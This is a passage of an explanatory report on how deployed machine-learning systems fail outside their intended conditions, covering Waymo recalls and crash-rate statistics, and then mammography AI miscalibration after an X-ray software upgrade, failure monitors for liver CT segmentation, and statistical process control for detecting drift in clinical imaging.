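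Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes soon afterwards. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. As with the floods, Waymo has removed a condition from the ODD because its cars can't yet handle it reliably. This restriction reduces availability much more, because it excludes every freeway trip to avoid a small number of closures.

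### Stopping for an officer and then driving on

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall, also for 4,488 vehicles, over how they behave at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian), reports that cars with software from before 17 September might stop for an officer's signals but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo had fixed this in software before it filed the recall.

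A car that stops has evidently detected something that requires stopping. It may then lose track of the officer, misread a later gesture as permission to go, or follow a rule that lets it start moving again after a set time. The published description fits all three explanations, and each would need a different correction.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses in 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then proceeded before the bus withdrew its stop arm. In both cases, the first response was at least partly right, but the car ended it too soon. Tests of perception monitors on single images can't reveal this kind of failure, because a car has to keep responding correctly for as long as the situation lasts.

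### What crash rates add

These recalls are weak evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are overall. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers quotes. In December 2025 the company said it had one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

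Both figures are the company's own, and such comparisons depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and conditions. But the difference is large enough that even a large error would not eliminate it. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance, a 95% reduction means Waymo had five. If it actually had ten, the reduction would still be 90%. Eleven lane incidents without a collision do not show that these cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

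The crash rate is also not evidence that the cars detect when they have left their region. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves without crashing adds miles to the record, which slightly lowers the crash rate, even though the car could have killed a worker in that lane.

An average can also hide a weakness on one type of road. Suppose that freeways account for 5% of Waymo's miles and that human drivers have the same serious-crash rate on every road. If Waymo matched that rate on freeways and had no serious crashes elsewhere, it would still have 95% fewer serious crashes overall than human drivers over the same distance. Nothing in the recalls suggests that its freeway record is this poor, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

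Fleet failures also cluster. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day. Cars running the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same set of cones, whereas human drivers differ more. A fleet's miles therefore provide fewer independent tests than one would expect from the total, and a million miles without an unusual closure provide almost no evidence of how the cars will handle the next one.

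Tesla has claimed that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving, but a person supervises FSD and can correct its mistakes, so even an accurate figure would measure the safety of the car and driver together. That figure could be high while the visibility monitor missed most exits from the safe region, as long as drivers usually noticed the fog themselves.

### What the public record leaves out

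Crash files can show that a monitor has failed, but not how often it fails. Suppose two fleets each encounter blinding glare 10,000 times. One fleet's monitor gives the driver a timely warning in 99% of these cases, and the other's in only 50%. If one in a hundred missed warnings leads to a crash, the first fleet has one crash and the second has 50. In both fleets, every crash file describes a monitor that gave no timely warning. To tell the monitors apart, investigators also need to know how often the cars encountered glare.

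Tesla's nine crashes have the same limitation. They show that the monitor can miss exits from the safe region in ordinary conditions, but not what share it misses. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. But mileage doesn't show how much of the driving took place in glare, fog or dust.

Public records seldom include correct warnings, because a driver who takes over in time has nothing to report. They seldom include needless warnings either. A monitor that alerted drivers every few minutes might never be recorded missing a departure from its region, but drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether a low number of crashes reflects good detection or constant warnings.

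Federal crash reports include a field for whether the vehicle was within its ODD. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) shows one where the field reads "Yes" for a collision between another car and a stopped Waymo on a cloudy day. The reporting company fills in the field itself, and only after a crash. A "Yes" also doesn't rule out a perception failure, since the CR-V was presumably within its ODD when it hit the dummy in reflective clothing.

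Some crashes may be missing from the data altogether. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined. According to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's cars report crashes over a wireless connection, so a car may send no data if a crash destroys the equipment. The missing crashes would then tend to be the most severe.

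The definition of a crash under FSD also affects the count. In further questions from Senator Markey's office, lawmakers asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the five-second disengagement window in Tesla's safety statistics. NHTSA's request to Tesla covers any crash in which FSD was active in the 15 seconds before impact. If FSD hands over control in dense fog and the driver crashes eight seconds later, the crash falls within NHTSA's window but outside a five-second one. A short window is therefore most likely to leave out crashes in which the warning came too late for the driver to recover.

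## How much accuracy do medical imaging systems lose in new clinics, and do monitors notice?

Screening clinics have better records than fleets of cars because they keep every image and learn within a few years which patients had the disease. Researchers can therefore run a model on old scans and count its mistakes without risk to anyone. In breast screening, such tests suggest that a good model still ranks images well in a new clinic, but that the threshold for acting on its scores can be badly wrong.

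### The Scottish evaluation

The largest threshold error was in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran Mia, a commercial cancer-detection system, on past mammograms from 55,916 women who attended routine screening there between 2016 and 2019. Mia scores each woman's images from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling her if the score is at or above a threshold, which its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set in advance at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recommended recalling 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the main test set. The screening service had recalled 5.0% of women.

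Mia could still tell cancers from healthy tissue, with an AUROC of 0.95. At the preset threshold, it flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the test set. But Kheiron had never evaluated it on the clinic's X-ray machines (Hologic Selenia Dimensions), and the threshold was far too low for the scores their images produced.

Kheiron then used a calibration set of 16,204 screening examinations to compute a new threshold for the site, 0.2938. When de Vries and colleagues plotted the results by month, Mia's patient recall rate jumped partway through the study, on a different date for each X-ray unit. According to the information stored with each image, every jump coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from 8.3%–13.2% before the upgrade to 23.8%–38.6% after it. The first human reader's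 monthly rate was 3.8%–6.9% before and 2.5%–7.9% after. The staggered dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, because a change in the local population would have affected all the units at about the same time.

Separate thresholds for the two software versions (0.2712 and 0.4319) brought the recall rate down to 13.0%. Mia would then have found 277 of the 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader, but it would have called back more than twice as many women as the reader did. Part of the excess comes from Kheiron's rule, which picks the threshold where sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) are about equal. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so nearly everyone called back is healthy, and with a specificity of 87.6% the recall rate can't be much below 12.4%. A stricter threshold would have lowered the recall rate but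 missed more cancers.

### Why the scores moved when the images looked normal

A mammography unit's software processes the raw X-ray measurements before radiologists see them, for example by reducing noise and adjusting contrast. De Vries and colleagues note that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect the images, but they don't know which one changed the scores. A radiologist looks at the shape of a mass and how it stands out from the surrounding tissue, which both remain visible after a slight change in processing. A network adds up many small numerical differences, so its score can shift if an upgrade pushes many of them in the same direction.

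Suppose a network's last step multiplies each of 512 features by 0.1, adds the results to get $z$, and converts $z$ to a score of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A healthy woman's image gives $z = -1.39$ and a score of 0.20, below the site's threshold of 0.2938. New processing then raises every feature by 0.02, too little to notice in any one of them. The sum rises by $512 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 1.02$, which brings the score to 0.41, above the threshold. If the changes had been the same size but random in direction, they would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.01. Real networks have both positive and negative weights, so new processing shifts the score only to the extent that its changes line up with those weights.

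This is a fairly pure case of covariate shift. If all the scores rise together, their order and the AUROC hardly change. The patient recall rate can still rise steeply, because many healthy women have scores just below the threshold.

### The same X-ray machine in another evaluation

Google's mammography system had a similar problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Its patient recall rate was 6.3% on images from the older Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% on images from the newer Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian. The two groups of women may have differed in other ways, but systems from two companies both called back more women than expected on the Dimensions.

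Google's system has declared limits. It doesn't process images of women with breast implants, sets with missing or extra views, or images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. Anyone can check these conditions, but none of them excludes a new type of X-ray machine.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it influence any decision. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system's patient recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers' rates were 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds, and for the rest of the study the system's rates were 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for first readers at both services. The team had aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of the first readers. The adjustment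 achieved this at one service, but at the other the gap was still about five points.

AUROC was 0.98 in both the past data and the London trial. The new machines probably explain only part of the shift, because human readers' habits and the share of women with cancer also changed between the two periods. The silent trial was close to ideal for patients, because the threshold was wrong for two weeks and no one was called back as a result.

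### Two deployments that went well

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the AI system, and 5.7 when neither did. Patient recall rates were almost the same, at 3.7% and 3.8%. Radiologists chose when to use the system, and some used it mainly for scans it had already tagged as normal, so the raw groups were not comparable and the result depends on a statistical correction. The result also held under several alternative corrections.

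A Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the full results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a normal result, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did so narrowly, since the data are compatible with a rise of up to 18%.

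Calibration explains some of the contrast with Grampian. Vara, the company behind the German system, set its thresholds on past images that were representative of German screening. It aimed to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and raise an alert on 1.5%, and the rates in the study were 56.7% and 1.5%. The scores therefore stayed close to where Vara had calibrated them, even though the sites used machines from five manufacturers. But Vara also monitored the predictions live and updated the AI models three times. The study therefore shows that a maintained system kept working, but not whether the original thresholds would have kept working without that maintenance. It also doesn't report results by manufacturer. The Swedish trial was less varied, with four screening sites in one part of the country.

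Workflow probably mattered at least as much. In the Scottish analysis, every score over the threshold counted as a call-back. The German system left the middle 40% or so of examinations unclassified. Its alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal, and prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led them to call back 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. If a software upgrade had tripled the number of alerts, radiologists would have lost time and might have become impatient, but they could have dismissed the extra alerts. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the system had tagged as normal.

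The Swedish system used Transpara, a program that scores examinations from 1 to 10, mainly to decide how many radiologists would read each one. Examinations that scored 10 went to two readers and the rest to one. If 10% of examinations score 10, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2%. If a shift in the images tripled the share of 10s, the average would rise to 1.3 readings and the reduction would shrink to 35%. The clinic would notice the extra work, and few women would be harmed.

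A downward shift would be more dangerous in this workflow. Radiologists would have less to read, so nobody would complain, but some women with cancer would lose their second reader. In Germany, fewer alerts would appear, so fewer missed cancers would get a second look. Human oversight therefore protects patients much better from a model that flags too many cases than from one that flags too few.

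Kheiron's experience also suggests that a system unusable in one role can be useful in another. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), the company's AI served as an additional reader after two radiologists, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

### New versions and small groups of patients

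A model can also change while the clinic stays the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The Swedish trial used the older one, version 1.7.

| Share of examinations that scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
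| Cancers found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had called back (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The update was an improvement overall, but it scored some cancers lower. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the images as at least moderately suspicious. Among interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the total stayed almost the same even though many individual scores changed. In the Swedish workflow, each cancer that fell below 10 would have had one reader instead of two. A clinic that saw only the new version's higher average would have no reason to suspect that some cancers now scored lower. The images all came from one model of X-ray machine, so the update might behave differently elsewhere.

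Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's system with the first reader by age, ethnicity, local deprivation and breast density, and found no systematic disadvantage for any group. This is reassuring for large groups but weak evidence for small ones, such as women with mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers in the study. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

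The clearest difference was between first and later screens. Among women attending for the first time, the system called back 7.1% and the first reader called back 11.8%. Among women who had attended before, the system called back more than the human readers did. Radiologists can compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, but this version of the system used only the new images. A clinic's results will therefore depend partly on its share of first-time patients, which isn't visible in any single image.

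### Catching a single bad result

None of these mammography studies tested a monitor in feature space, so the evidence on monitors comes from other types of scan. A monitor's task also depends on the kind of failure, which may be one patient's unusual scan or a slight change in all of a clinic's scans at once.

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested monitors for a network that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas already used to outline the liver in CT scans. They used 400 scans from the hospital's own records and 100 from outside, and the study covered 73 sites in eight countries. Three readers rated each outline, which counted as a failure if most of them thought it needed major editing. There were 13 failures among the hospital's scans (3%) and five among the outside ones (5%), and the average ratings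 were almost identical. The network evidently lost little accuracy on the outside scans. Most of its failures came from patients' anatomy or disease, such as an enlarged left lobe or large cysts.

The deployed system already consists of five networks trained on different parts of the data, and the best monitor compares their liver outlines in pairs. For each pair, it calculates what share of each outline's surface lies within 2 millimetres of the other's, and it rejects the result if average agreement is low. Bennett and colleagues call this Pairwise Surface DSC. An older version compares the volumes inside the outlines, which can agree well even when part of the boundary is wrong.

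| Monitor | Failures caught, of 18 | AUROC, hospital's own scans | AUROC, outside scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 9 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Softmax with rescaled scores | 3 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Energy score | 4 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Variation between the five networks | 15 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Agreement of volumes | 16 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Agreement of surfaces | 18 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

This is one of the best results for any monitor in real use, but there were only 18 failures. Although the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The monitor also rejected 12% of the good outlines from the hospital and 23% of those from outside, or about 68 in all. A radiologist who checked every rejected scan would look at 86 of the 500 and find a real failure in about one in five.

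A monitor can have the same weakness as Mia. The best monitor ranked the outside scans almost perfectly, but the threshold set on the hospital's scans rejected nearly a quarter of the good outlines.

### Why failures have to be found again

Bennett and colleagues set their thresholds using 400 further scans, which a radiologist had sorted into successes and failures. They chose the value that maximised the share of failures caught minus the share of good results rejected. This method requires known failures, and a good model produces few. The radiologist found 52 among the 400. If failures were as rare as in the hospital's test scans, a radiologist would have to review about 1,600 scans to find that many.

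An updated model fails on different scans, and the five networks may agree more or less closely than before. The old threshold may then be wrong, and setting a new one requires finding enough of the new model's failures. Bennett and colleagues describe this as impractical at scale. The search takes longer as the model improves, and a developer who releases several updates a year might never finish one search before the next is due. Recalibrating Mia also required cases that are slow to collect. The calibration set included 200 women with confirmed cancer, and at the Grampian service's detection rate it takes about 25,000 screening examinations to find that many. After the software upgrade there were so few cancers that Kheiron needed 35 more to get a stable threshold.

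Developers could avoid the search by setting a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary scans, as conformal methods do, but they would then have no estimate of how many failures the monitor misses.

Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure. The radiologist who labelled the calibration set would have failed 10% of the hospital's test scans, while 3% failed by majority vote. The threshold was therefore based on a stricter standard than the one used to evaluate it, and this radiologist might also have failed some of the scans counted as false alarms.

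### Detecting the wrong differences

Some monitors measure doubt about an answer by checking whether several networks agree. Others look for unfamiliar scans, and these have a poorer record in three-dimensional imaging. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) tested six published methods of this second kind on two networks, one trained to outline lung nodules in CT scans and the other to outline a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in MRI scans. The tests used 13 kinds of scan unlike the training data, with thresholds set to reject 5% of ordinary scans.

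The best published method, SVD, summarises a network's features by their singular values (numbers that describe the main patterns in a matrix) and measures the distance to the nearest training scan. It missed 31% of outside scans on average. MOOD-1, a separate network trained to find artificial defects, missed 38%, and methods based on the network's uncertainty did much worse. Vasiliuk and colleagues then built a simple method that doesn't use the network, and it missed only 25%. It counts how many points in the scan have each level of brightness and compares the resulting histogram with those of the training scans.

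They also used the Dice score to measure how much each change worsened the network's outlines. The score is 1 when an outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The table shows five of the 13 tests.

| Change in the scans | Dice score, before and after | SVD missed | Histograms missed | MOOD-1 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, different scanners | 0.50 to 0.18 | 89% | 88% | 73% |
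| CT, local image damage | 0.50 to 0.32 | 37% | 49% | 11% |
| MRI, different scanners | 0.92 to 0.89 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| MRI, patient movement | 0.92 to 0.91 | 58% | 0% | 73% |
| MRI, local image damage | 0.92 to 0.57 | 33% | 47% | 30% |

The network became much less accurate when the CT scanners changed, and all three methods missed most of the affected scans. Two of the three flagged every scan from the new MRI machines, although the network could outline those almost as well as before. A hospital that used the histogram monitor would have rejected all of these MRI scans and accepted most of the CT scans on which the network failed. Vasiliuk and colleagues caution that their datasets may differ in more ways than the one each test names, so the change of scanner may not fully explain the drop in accuracy on CT.

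They also point out that some detections in their benchmark are not useful. In MRI scans of healthy people, for example, the network often correctly outlined nothing, so rejecting such a scan would be a false alarm.

### Catching a slow change across a clinic

A monitor that can't detect a change from a single scan may still detect it from a thousand. Factories have long used statistical process control to detect changes across many measurements. An inspector plots a measurement over time on a control chart and investigates when it moves outside limits based on its normal variation, usually three standard deviations either side of the mean.

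Suppose a monitor gives ordinary scans a strangeness score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rejects any scan that scores below −3 or above 3. If a software upgrade raises every score by 0.5, the share of scans rejected rises from 0.27% to 0.64%. A clinic with 100 scans a day would go from about one rejection every four days to two every three days, which is easy to overlook. But the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so limits set three standard deviations from the mean would be −0.3 and 0.3 for the daily average. After the upgrade, that average would be around 0.5, with about a 98% chance of exceeding 0.3 on the first day.

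Smaller changes need several days of data. If the upgrade raised scores by only 0.1, the daily average would stay within its limits for about six weeks on average before an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, reacts sooner because it adds up small deviations in the same direction. Each day it updates a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0, \; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k)$$

Here $x_i$ is the day's average, $\mu_0$ is the normal mean, and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. A second total tracks downward changes in the same way. With the usual settings, $k$ is half a standard deviation of the daily average (0.05), and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds four standard deviations (0.4).

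| Day after the upgrade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Running total | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

No single day reaches 0.3, but the total passes 0.4 on the eighth day, which is about the average delay for a change of this size. Detecting the change this quickly means accepting a false alarm roughly every 170 days. The chart can't work on a single scan, because individual scores vary ten times as much as the daily average, which hides the change.

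Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration combined such charts with distances in feature space. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, compared each image's features with the average for the training images, using either Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity generally worked better. For single images, they rejected anything more than three standard deviations from the mean:

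| Ordinary images | Outside images | Outside images caught | Ordinary images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices from other angles | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from an American collection | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

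If the scores followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would reject only 0.27% of ordinary images. The actual rejection rates were up to 60 times as high, so the usual factory limits can't be used without checking them on real scans. Detection also depended on the choice of features. With features from an autoencoder, the monitor caught only 1.4% of the CT slices from other angles.

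Zamzmi and colleagues then simulated two months at a clinic with 100 images a day. Up to 1% of the images in the first month were unlike those the system was trained on, rising to a few per cent in the second. CUSUM raised an alarm within two days for CT slices and on the first day for non-chest scans. A chart of daily averages took four days to detect the CT slices and then mostly returned to within its limits. CUSUM also detected children's X-rays quickly, but it had raised some false alarms before the change.

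The simulated clinics received a few plainly wrong images a day, whereas in Grampian every image changed slightly. The comparison between American and Spanish X-rays is closer to the Grampian case. If a clinic's images changed as much as these two collections differ, rejections would rise from about 17 in 100 images to 85, which would be obvious without a sophisticated chart. Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm wouldn't identify the cause. It also wouldn't show whether the model had become less accurate.

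### What would have caught the upgrade in Grampian?

A feature-space chart might well have detected the new software, but a simpler chart of Mia's patient recall rate could have been enough. Suppose an X-ray unit examines 50 women a day and Mia normally flags 11% of them. The chart's upper limit for a day is about 24%. If the rate rises to 30% after the upgrade, the chart will probably raise an alarm on the first or second day. The clinic would need a separate chart for each unit. If it pooled the data from five units and upgraded only one, the overall rate would rise from 11% to about 15%, and the chart would raise an alarm on only about one day in six.

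An even simpler check was possible because each image file recorded the software version. A rule requiring recalibration whenever an unfamiliar version appeared would have taken effect before Mia scored any new images. But someone would have had to think of the rule in advance, and when the study began, de Vries and colleagues knew of no differences between the five units.

None of these checks would easily detect a loss of sensitivity that leaves the patient recall rate unchanged. Such a loss could occur when a clinic responds to a shift by raising the threshold until the recall rate looks normal again, as the London team did. Among 10,000 women, about six months' work for the Grampian service, some 80 have a cancer that screening can find. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would reduce the number the model finds from 72 to 64, but chance alone changes such a count by about eight either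 way. If the radiologists miss the same cancers as the model, the clinic may not learn of them until the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening, which in Britain is three years later.
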